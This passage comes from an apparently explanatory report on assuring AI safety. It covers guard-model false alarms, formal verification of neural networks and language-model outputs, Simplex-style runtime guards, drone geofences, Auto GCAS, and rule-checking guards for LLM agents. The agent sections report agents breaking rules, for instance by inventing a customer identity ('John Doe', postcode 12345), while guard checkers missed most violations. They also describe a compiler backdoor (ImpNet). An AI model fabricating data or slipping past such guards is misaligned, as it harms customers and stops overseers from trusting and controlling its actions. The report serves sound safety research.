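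Few studies have measured how often filters make the same errors. Ron and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested often made the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. *SilentCall* (2026) found less overlap between two small guard models from the Qwen family that checked the actions of AI agents. The smaller model alone flagged 322 harmless actions, the larger alone flagged 392, and both flagged 113. The smaller model flagged harmless commands that seemed irrelevant to the task, while the larger flagged legitimate work that needed special access. Their similar overall false-alarm rates hid this difference.

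If the system blocked an action only when both models objected, it would raise 113 false alarms instead of 435 or 505. But an overlap of 14% doesn't show that the models' errors are independent. If their errors were independent and they had checked 10,000 harmless actions, they would have shared only about 22 false alarms.

Safety depends more on the harmful actions that both models miss, and these can follow a different pattern. *SilentCall* describes two attacks that a small model let through but both larger models in the test blocked. This is encouraging, but two attacks are far too few to estimate a rate. Before a company counts a second filter as extra protection, it should run both filters on the same large set of attacks and count how many get past both.

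## Can formal proof show that a learned model will not fail?

Testing two filters on the same attacks shows only how they handle those attacks, whereas a formal proof can cover every input in a chosen set. For a neural network, engineers specify a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the first set gives an output in the second.

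For the shuttle bus, engineers could start from one greyscale photograph of a pedestrian, 100 pixels wide and 100 high. The input set could contain every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most one brightness step out of 255. The acceptable outputs would be those that label the image as a person. The set would contain about 10⁴⁷⁷¹ images, too many to test individually, but a verifier may be able to prove for all of them at once that the model's output is acceptable.

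### A small example

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units. A ReLU unit passes a positive number on unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method tracks the smallest and largest value each part can take. Each unit gives a number between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the claim, because the method treats the units separately and so allows both to equal 1 at the same time. In fact, the first unit reaches 1 only when x is 1, and the second only when x is −1.

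The verifier can do better by splitting the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit gives 0 and y equals x, which is at most 1. If x is below 0, the first unit gives 0 and y equals −x, which is also at most 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so y never exceeds 1 and the claim is true.

Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each unit either passes its input on or gives zero, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. Ten units have up to 1,024 combinations, and 300 have up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A network can reach all of them if each unit has its own independent input that can be positive or negative. Usually, many combinations can't occur, and many units' inputs stay on one side of zero for the whole input set, so the verifier doesn't have to split those units.

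No known verification method is fast for every network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 test problems, each made by turning a logic puzzle with up to 100 true-or-false variables into a small ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would also solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and computer scientists know of no way to do that. Four of the tools in the competition still solved all 100 problems, so the worst case can be a poor guide to how hard engineers' actual problems are.

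### What the main methods guarantee

Exact solvers will eventually either prove a claim or produce a counterexample, an input that breaks it. An early one was Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017. It extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to handle ReLU units, and it splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Some of the original proofs took days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, with a time limit of about two minutes per problem.

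Bound propagation calculates limits on each layer's values from the limits on the layer before. Better versions use straight lines as limits instead of fixed numbers. In the small example, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1, which proves that y is at most 1 without splitting the problem. But at x = 0 the lines still only show that y is at most 1, when the network gives 0. These gaps can build up over many layers, so the best tools split the problem wherever the bounds are too loose and try again. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which doesn't mean that the network is unsafe.

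Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues developed for large networks in 2019, gives a statistical guarantee. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and takes the most common label. If a label wins with probability p, which must be above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

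If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, R is about 1.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That covers changing one pixel value from black to white. But a standard colour image has 150,528 values, and a change spread evenly over all of them could be at most 0.003 each, less than one brightness step.

The method works on networks of any size because it only has to run them. However, it estimates p by sampling, so the guarantee is not certain. If 700 noisy copies all get the same label, engineers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The guarantee applies to the majority vote, not the original network, so the system has to run the network hundreds of times for each answer.

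### How large a network can a verifier handle?

Childress, Collyer and Knapp (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning*, say that beyond roughly ten million parameters, verifiers either run out of time or give bounds too loose to be useful. The latest competition results don't support such a simple limit. In July 2026, 13 tools competed on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 94% of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It did very differently on different kinds of network:

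| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
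| Image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

VGGNet-16 is well above the supposed limit, but the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about it, and three other tools each solved at least 15. α,β-CROWN had much more trouble with transformers nearly 2,000 times smaller.

These sets of problems aren't equally hard. Some of the VGGNet-16 problems varied only one pixel, and the tools had an average of 20 minutes for each, compared with 100 seconds for each transformer problem. The transformer set also excluded the images that were easiest to verify. But the results show that the number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The number of units that can fall on either side of zero across the input set matters more. When only one pixel varies, most units stay on the same side of zero, even in a huge network.

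The type of calculation also affects how hard a model is to verify. An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, also multiplies together pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) names these products as one reason transformers are harder to verify.

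Childress and colleagues are still right that nobody can verify a modern language model in this way. Ladner and Althoff (2026) say in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a whole language model, so they worked on one layer at a time, using models such as GPT-2, which dates from 2019. They built each layer's input set from the values that appeared when they replaced words with synonyms. They did not carry the full set forward from the earlier layers, so their proofs do not combine into a proof about the whole model.

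*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and tries to certify that small changes to the input won't alter the most likely next token. But it estimates one of the bounds it needs from 20 random samples, then doubles the estimate as a safety margin. An input outside the sample could still exceed that bound, so the result is strong evidence but not a complete proof.

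Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give results for such networks sorting small photographs into ten categories. One of the best gets 83.5% of the photographs right, while the best ordinary networks get more than 99% right. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier can also prove that the first network's answer stays right if every pixel value changes by up to two brightness steps. A similar network gets 57.2% right, and for 35.5% a verifier can prove that its answer stays right under changes of up to eight steps.

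### Bounding a language model's answers

A language model usually chooses its words at random, so engineers may want to know how likely it is to give a bad answer to a particular prompt. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that puts firm limits on this probability without analysing the network's internal calculations.

BEAVER treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token. It repeatedly extends the most likely unfinished answer and passes each finished one to a program that checks whether it is acceptable. Suppose it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 55% and unacceptable ones with a total of 25%. The remaining 20% is unexplored, so the chance of an acceptable answer is between 55% and 75%. More exploration can only narrow this range.

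Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three problems: leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text. They called a prompt risky if BEAVER proved that the chance of an acceptable answer was below 90%, and safe if it proved that the chance was at least 90%. Of 300 toxic-text prompts, BEAVER certified 281 as risky and one as safe for Gemma-3-12B, and 54 as risky and 142 as safe for Qwen3-4B. It couldn't settle the rest. For toxic text, it certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled answers at random with the same computing budget. It took about two minutes per prompt for both toxic text and code.

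The guarantee applies only to one version of a model, one prompt and one program for judging answers. It holds only if the model draws each token from its original probabilities, which many services adjust, and if answers stop at a fixed length. In these tests the maximum was 16 or 32 tokens, about a sentence or two. Longer answers have many more possible branches, so checking them takes more computation.

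A "safe" prompt can still produce a bad answer up to one time in ten. To show that the rate is below one in a million, BEAVER would have to leave less than a millionth of the probability unexplored. For Qwen3-4B and toxic text, it left an average of 22% unexplored. So BEAVER is already useful for proving that a model is risky, but much less so for proving that one is dependable.

Wadhwa and colleagues went back to statistics to draw conclusions about prompts in general. They drew 300 prompts for each problem at random from a larger collection of requests combined with instructions meant to provoke bad behaviour. They could then be 95% confident that at least 42% of the email prompts in that collection were risky for each of the five models. That figure doesn't apply to prompts outside the collection.

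### The proved network and the one that runs

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their numbers. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format can't represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different results. Calculations that keep different numbers of digits can also differ, which was one reason Claude sometimes lost its most likely token.

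The differences are usually tiny, but they matter when an output is close to the limit. The competition's organisers used to accept counterexamples that broke the problem's conditions very slightly, so in principle one tool could correctly prove a claim while another correctly refuted it. For 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the conditions exactly, and ran every counterexample with the same version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could still come out differently elsewhere. Engineers can reduce this problem by proving a stricter limit than they need, or by using a verifier that allows for rounding. One of the competing tools, PyRAT, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

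A compiler, which translates the network into instructions for a particular chip, can introduce larger differences. Childress and colleagues describe an attack called ImpNet, in which a compromised compiler adds a hidden branch that stays inactive until a particular input appears. The original network doesn't contain this branch, so a proof about it would be correct but wouldn't apply to the compiled program. Faulty or malicious hardware can have the same effect.

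Such differences can also arise by accident. Servers often process several users' requests together to save time. Childress and colleagues report that 269 real models leaked data between such requests because of a badly designed operation. A proof that considers one input at a time would miss this. To guard against these differences, engineers can compare the compiled program with the verified network, or sign each version so that any change is detectable.

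The verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The winner did so once, and another tool did so 955 times, mainly because of a late bug in the code that wrote its counterexamples. One tool reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while the winner proved 123. This might be a real advance, but the set contained almost no false claims that could have exposed a faulty proof. The organisers eventually want every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

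### Nobody can define a pedestrian

Engineers can write the requirement for aircraft collision avoidance in terms of distances, angles and speeds, but they can't do this for detecting a pedestrian in a camera image. Even with faster computers and better compilers, they would still have to work out what to prove.

Most image problems in the competition get around this by starting from a photograph that a person has labelled. The claim to prove is that every very similar image gets the same label. This claim is precise, but it covers only images close to that one photograph, and it concerns consistency more than correctness. If the bus's network fails to recognise someone in a wheelchair, a verifier might prove that it also fails for every slightly lighter or darker version of the image.

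Another approach uses a second network to define the images. In one set of competition problems, this network draws a road with a car at a chosen distance, and four more numbers vary the scene. The verifier tries to prove that the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every image drawn from a given range of these numbers. This covers far more variety than changing pixels does, but only the variety that the drawing network has learned. If its training pictures contained no motorcycles, the proof does not cover scenes with motorcycles.

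Harmful advice is at least as hard to define. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and their guarantees are relative to the program that judges the answers. For toxic text, that program was itself a learned model. BEAVER's limits are exact for the probability that this model flags an answer as toxic, but how well they reflect the probability of real harm depends on how accurately the model classifies answers.

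The competition also includes small text classifiers, some of which recognise medical questions. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generated several rewordings of a sentence and drew the smallest box that contained all of their lists. α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier gave the right answer throughout the box in 418 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. But some points in a box may not correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample might be harmless. Other rewordings may fall outside the box, so a proof might not cover a sentence that a patient would write.

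### Does mathematics rule out verification?

Hasan (2026) argues in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* that verification has a more basic limit, which no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, whereas a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because the program would have to contain most of them.

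Hasan considers records of what an AI system did, each containing an input, an output and the policy that applies. He proves that if n is large enough, a sound verifier can't prove of any record that it complies with the policy and has complexity above n. If it could, someone could write a short program that searches through all possible proofs until it finds one of such a statement, then prints the record. That program would be a short description of a record that was proved to have no short description, which is a contradiction.

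The theorem is sound and closely follows a result that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, but it doesn't support Hasan's conclusion that no verifier can certify every compliant record above a given complexity. The verifier fails because it can't prove that the record is complex, and it may still be able to prove that the record complies.

Suppose the policy limits the bus to 30 kilometres an hour, and each record contains a gigabyte of camera data followed by a chosen speed of 20. The camera data can be random, so the record's complexity can be enormous. A checker can still certify every compliant record by reading only the speed. Hasan's own remedy, attaching a proof of compliance to each output, also depends on such proofs existing.

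A better-known result does set a real limit, because it shows that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever do something forbidden. This matters for AI agents that write and run their own software. Engineers can work around the limit by refusing to run any program that comes without a proof that it won't do anything forbidden, but they will also reject some harmless ones. The result also doesn't apply to a network that makes a fixed number of calculations for each input. A verifier can in principle always settle questions about such a network, although it might take too long to be practical.

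### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proof is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others set out in 2024. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes. When certainty isn't possible, the proof can instead put an upper limit on the probability of harm.

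For the bus, the world model would describe how well the brakes work on different surfaces and how people move. The specification might be that the moving bus never hits a person. This is much closer to what passengers and pedestrians care about than a claim about pixels is.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough. A proof about the bus does not apply when ice makes the road more slippery than the model allows. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative, and prefer to surround learned models with simpler systems that engineers can verify.

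Supporters reply that the model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the side of caution. For example, it needn't predict where a pedestrian will go if it allows for movement in any direction at up to 3 metres a second. This works where there is plenty of room, but caution can make a system useless. Someone standing 1.5 metres from a bus's path could step into it within half a second. Even with instant reactions, a bus that slows by 5 metres a second every second could stop in that time only if it was travelling below 9 kilometres an hour, so it would have to drive that slowly past every busy pavement.

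The designers could instead use a model that estimates how likely people are to step out. They would then need data on rare behaviour, so they would again face the problem of testing for rare failures. The bus also relies on a learned model to locate pedestrians, and that model has no specification.

Supporters also expect AI to do much of the work of building models and finding proofs. This has become more plausible now that AI systems can write difficult proofs. Ladner and colleagues report that Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, was built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code and solved only 56 fewer problems than the winner. Making proofs easier to produce weakens the objection that verification takes too much effort, but people still have to decide whether the world model is accurate and whether the specification leaves anything out. Both are easier to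 judge for a power grid or a factory than for a city street or a medical chatbot.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop this approach. DARPA, the American defence research agency, funds related work through its Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning programme, which has supported both research behind the 2026 competition and Bloomfield and Rushby's more sceptical report.

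## Can a small verified guard make an unverified model safe?

Nobody can yet prove that a large learned model will always behave acceptably, but engineers may not need such a proof. If a much smaller program can override the model, they can try to prove that this program keeps the system safe whatever the model does.

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s and called it Simplex. They wanted engineers to be able to install new control software on a running machine without a bug causing an accident. A Simplex system has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, and a simple controller that performs less well but that engineers understand completely. A small checking program switches control between them.

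If the complex controller is a learned model, the system repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The model proposes an action.
2. The checker predicts what state the action would leave the system in.
3. The checker tests whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe from that state.
4. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over.

In the third step of a Simplex system, the checker allows an action only if the simple controller could still recover from the predicted next state. This is stricter than checking that the next state is harmless. A bus that is two metres from a wall and moving towards it at 30 kilometres an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. If the system starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are right, it always stays in one. This argument doesn't depend on how the model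 works, so it still holds after developers retrain the model.

Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind of checking runtime verification. Engineers who verify a design in advance have to cover every situation it might meet, whereas a runtime check only has to cover the situation the system is in. Aviation already has similar arrangements. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* gives the example of a system that should fail no more than once in a billion hours. Its main channel meets only a moderate development standard, but its monitor meets the strictest one.

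### A geofenced drone

A geofence is a boundary that a drone must not cross. *Defining a Good Geofence for UAS*, by Hayhurst, Dill and colleagues, gives an example of why one might be needed. An unmanned aircraft escaped from Fort Huachuca, an army base in Arizona, and ended up at Bergen Peak in Colorado, about 1,000 kilometres away.

NASA developed Safeguard, a guard for small drones. It enforces rules set before the flight, such as areas to stay inside or outside and limits on height and speed, according to *SAFEGUARD* by Dill, Young and Hayhurst. It works independently of the autopilot, and the prototype weighs about a pound, according to Tech Briefs. The guard has to measure the drone's position and velocity, but it doesn't have to recognise anything, so it needs no learned model.

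The override has to start before the drone reaches the boundary. A NASA patent application by Dill, Smalling and colleagues describes calculating the minimum safe distance during the flight. For a drone that can brake, a simple version of the calculation is

d = vt + v²/(2a) + e

Here v is the speed towards the boundary, t is the delay before braking starts, a is the deceleration, and e is the largest possible error in the measured position. Suppose a drone flies towards the boundary at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to start braking, slows by 5 metres a second every second, and has a position error of up to 3 metres. The guard must act at least 7.5 + 22.5 + 3 = 33 metres from the boundary. At 30 metres a second, the distance rises to 108 metres.

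A cruder fallback is to cut the motors. The drone then keeps moving forwards as it falls, so the distance it travels also depends on its height. Without air resistance, a fall from height h takes √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. From 120 metres, that is about 5 seconds, in which the drone travels another 74 metres. With the same delay and position error, the guard has to act about 85 metres from the boundary. A drone crossing a field 200 metres wide would get only 115 metres before the guard cut its power, compared with 167 metres if it could brake. Wind can also carry a falling drone further, so NASA cut the power of drones near a boundary and studied how they fell.

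NASA formally verified only part of this. MathWorks' *NASA's new technology paralyzes drones that enter restricted areas* quotes the agency as saying that it verified the algorithms that check whether a boundary is valid and detect how close the drone is to it. A proof of this kind can show that the program gets the geometry right for every position and every valid boundary, including oddly shaped ones, but not that the position sensor is accurate, that the cut-off switch works or that the wind will stay within the assumed limits. Engineers still need simulations and flight tests for some of these questions.

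The proof also covers only the boundary rule. A drone that stays inside its fence can still hit someone there, and cutting its motors is safe only if nobody is underneath.

### Trusting the model or what surrounds it

Bloomfield and Rushby contrast two ways to make a system with a learned model safe. In the trustworthiness perspective, developers try to make the model itself reliable through careful training, internal safeguards and examination. In the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby prefer, engineers assume as little as possible about the model and rely on simpler systems around it. They note that engineers have long treated bought-in software of uncertain quality in much the same way.

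Most real designs combine the two, because many guards also need a learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore distinguish guards that engineers can assure by conventional methods, such as geofences, from guards that depend on learned perception. Littlewood and Rushby's risk calculation requires a guard with a credible chance of being perfect, and only the first kind can meet that requirement.

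A guard for the shuttle bus would depend heavily on perception. Engineers could write one that checks every action against the laws of motion, and prove that it calculates stopping distances correctly. But if the guard uses the same list of nearby objects as the model, it will approve driving into a pedestrian whom the camera network has missed.

| Protection | If the camera network misses a pedestrian | Can engineers assure it? |
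|---|---|---|
| None | The bus may hit them | No |
| A guard that uses the same list of objects | The guard treats the road as clear | No |
| A guard with its own learned perception | The guard may detect them | No |
| A simple radar guard | The bus brakes hard if the radar detects them | Yes, for the hazards that radar can detect |

### Crude guards and capable guards

The radar guard is simple enough to assure, but it reacts late and can only brake hard. It also misses many kinds of accident, because a forward collision is only one type. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite tests in which existing automatic braking systems gave no protection against cars crossing at a junction.

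A guard with learned perception could detect that a child is about to run into the road and slow the bus gently. But engineers would then rely on a second model whose failures they can't rule out.

A guard might be able to stay simple because it might not need to understand how a danger arose. Dangerous situations can arise in many ways, but at the last second only a few responses are useful, mainly braking and swerving. This argument is persuasive for an object directly ahead, but the guard still has to detect the object and choose the right response.

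Bloomfield and Rushby's main answer is to use both a simple guard and a learned one. Suppose a car's main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. A simple backup would treat the object as an obstruction and brake hard at the last moment. Engineers can add a learned safety system between the two that also treats the object as an obstruction but detects it earlier and changes lanes.

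This middle layer makes emergency interventions rarer, as the limitation system does at a nuclear plant, but the safety guarantee still depends on the backup. The backup can't protect against hazards it doesn't detect, and for those the car relies on learned models.

Another suggestion is to use several simple guards and switch between them. A radar that triggers the brakes may suit slow traffic, while a guard for motorways could scan further ahead and slow the car earlier. The system would then need a reliable way to choose the right guard.

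Bloomfield and Rushby warn that checking and responding both add complexity and can create new hazards. The layers can also interfere with each other. For example, a car's main system may have to choose a worse manoeuvre because a safe one would trigger the emergency brakes. Engineers therefore have to design the layers together to avoid needless interventions, while keeping them different enough that they don't all fail at once.

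### A guard designed not to interfere

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. Fighter pilots can black out in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the F-16 had already received six warning systems without any change in its accident rate. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, and the systems often went off so early that other pilots ignored them or switched them off.

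The designers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements, as Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or aircraft.
2. Do not impede the mission.
3. Avoid hitting the ground.

Preventing crashes ranks last, although it is the system's whole purpose. According to FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the system therefore turns itself off if it can't verify the readings from its orientation sensors, because a wrong reading could make it fly the aircraft into the ground. When the readings are good, a monitor predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of ground heights. If a crash is imminent, a controller rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

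To decide when the system should act, the designers asked test pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. This gave them a "nuisance budget", the time between when a pilot would stop seeing a recovery as needless and the last moment when it could prevent a crash. If that time were 1.5 seconds and the jet were descending at 200 metres a second, the system would have to start the recovery within a 300-metre range of heights.

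The evidence that it works is good. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries during 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, that would put the failure rate below about one in 560 if the tests were representative. Lockheed Martin, which helped to develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Each count relies on a judgment that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, but some cases are hard to dispute, such as that of a student who had lost consciousness and came round as the system was pulling the jet up. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s had no such crashes for more than eight years after the system was introduced.

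Lockheed Martin gives no figure for unwanted activations of Auto GCAS. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* says that engineers adjusted the system after 2010, partly to make unwanted activations less likely. These activations are probably tolerable, since pilots can switch the system off and the Air Force was still expanding its use in 2026, but this evidence is indirect.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The researchers also said pilots might overcompensate. Two arrows on the pilot's display move toward each other as the system gets closer to acting, and pilots could use them to fly lower than they otherwise would.

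Engineers can't simply copy this ranking for a learned model. Auto GCAS can turn itself off when it might be wrong because a trained pilot is normally in control and will usually keep the aircraft safe. If a guard around an unverified model turned itself off, the model would run unprotected, possibly because of the same bad weather or broken sensor that was causing the model's errors. A driverless bus should usually stop if its guard's radar is unreliable.

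### Turning instructions into rules for agents

Some actions by software agents are as easy to check as a drone's position. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) describes a guard that examines a command before an agent runs it. If the command searches files with the program grep, for example, the guard checks that grep is installed, the command is correctly formed and every option in it exists. The guard sometimes refuses a valid command, but the agent can recover from that more easily than from a command that silently does the wrong thing.

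Most rules that people want agents to follow are harder to check because they exist only in ordinary language. For example, a program might translate "never delete a file unless there is a backup" as "whenever the agent deletes a file, it must also make a backup". The translated rule is well-formed, but a guard could enforce it perfectly and still let an agent delete the file first and then back up an empty folder.

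*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies of formal methods for agents and concluded that translation into formal language was the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. Of its translations, 96.1% were well-formed but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%.

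GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do much better. The benchmark also tested planning problems, which describe a starting point and a goal, so the figures may not apply to safety rules. But any translator can produce a rule that has the correct form and the wrong meaning. Software can check the form automatically, but checking the meaning requires someone who knows what the rule was supposed to mean. People can reduce the risk by writing a few important rules by hand and testing them on examples of actions that the guard should allow or block.

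### What happened when a guard blocked agents

Even a correct rule may not lead to a good result. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop and had to follow rules such as checking a customer's identity before changing an order. In the guarded version, the same language model also planned each step and checked each proposed action against the rules. If the checker rejected an action, the agent could try again, but after three rejections the last proposal went ahead anyway.

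For one model in the shop, the guard reportedly intercepted 94.1% of the actions that broke the rules. Yet the agents hardly ever completed a task without breaking one:

| Model and setting | Completed, no guard | Completed, with guard | Completed within the rules, no guard | Completed within the rules, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
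| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The guard didn't spoil tasks that the agents would otherwise have completed safely, because they completed almost none safely without it. It made little difference to either result, but the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with it.

The 94.1% figure is also hard to reconcile with the table. In the shop, about 97% of the tasks that the guarded GPT-OSS-20B completed still involved a violation. The checker probably missed most of the violations. The three-rejection limit can't explain them, because fewer than 1.5% of guarded conversations reached it. Nearly all of this model's violations in the shop involved made-up information, such as a customer's identity. When one customer hesitated to give personal details, the unguarded agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the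 simulated shop accepted it.

A simpler guard might do better here. Sah and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, a program that blocks any identifier that hasn't appeared in an earlier result from the company's systems. It would also have to accept details the customer had typed, but it wouldn't need a language model to judge whether a name looked plausible.

### Why blocking one step isn't enough

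A drone stopped by the geofence switches to a simple fallback, but when a guard blocks an agent, the model that proposed the bad action often has to decide what to do next. Sah and colleagues found that agents failed to come up with a safe alternative after nearly 85% of interventions. In one successful case, an airline agent tried to change a booking without checking the customer's identity. After the guard blocked it, the agent asked for the missing details and finished the task properly.

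Blocking can also leave a task half done. Suppose a customer asks an agent to move them to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, which the rules allow, and then tries to buy a new ticket that costs more than the guard permits. The guard blocks the purchase, so the customer has no flight. Neither the cancellation nor the block is wrong on its own, but together they leave the customer worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

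Long tasks make this more likely. A guard that wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions will interrupt about a third of 20-step tasks if its mistakes are independent.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by checking the whole plan before the first step, or by putting the steps that can't be undone last. The airline's agent could reserve the new seat before cancelling the old one. A guard can also steer the agent towards an allowed action instead of only blocking a forbidden one. Agent-C, a system by Dantas and colleagues, checks the model's next action against the rules as the model writes it, and makes the model produce one that complies. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the share of tasks completed rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

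Guards don't have to make agents less useful, but the evidence on both sides is thin. Sah and colleagues used two fairly small models, and Agent-C achieved full compliance with rules that its developers had already written in a formal language. Dantas and colleagues gave their lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rested on only one or two narrow studies.

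### When the design works

A small verified guard needs a rule it can measure, sensors it can rely on, a safe state it can reach, enough time to get there, and few false trips. How far a system meets these conditions depends on its job:

| Condition | Geofenced drone | Shuttle bus in traffic | Agent that changes bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable rule | Stay inside a line | Keep a stopping distance, though not "expect a child to run out" | Stay under a price limit, though not "serve the customer well" |
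| Reliable sensing | Navigation equipment | Radar, for some objects | Company records, but not every message or web page |
| Reachable safe state | The ground, if nobody is below | Usually a halt | Often none once the task is half done |
| Enough time | Yes, with a wide margin | Not if someone steps out just ahead | Usually, because the action can wait |
| Few false trips | Likely away from the boundary | Difficult with a crude guard | Depends on how well people write the rule |

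Meeting one condition well can't make up for failing another. Even with perfect radar, the bus can't stop in time if a pedestrian steps out a metre ahead of it.

Engineers can often create a missing condition by restricting what the model can do. A bus that slows to walking pace near a school has more time to stop. An agent that can reserve tickets but not cancel them can always fall back on the customer's existing booking. Both restrictions make the system less useful, and a company has to decide whether the stronger guarantee is worth that loss.

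## When can a machine's check replace a person's?

When engineers can't build an automatic safeguard they trust, they often ask a person to check instead. For example, a nurse reviews a chatbot's advice, an operator watches a self-driving car, or a programmer approves each command before an AI agent runs it. Whether a machine could take over depends partly on how well people do this job, which researchers have measured by planting mistakes and counting how many the checkers find.

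### How well people check

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the British Medical Journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors, or 29%. Training made little difference.

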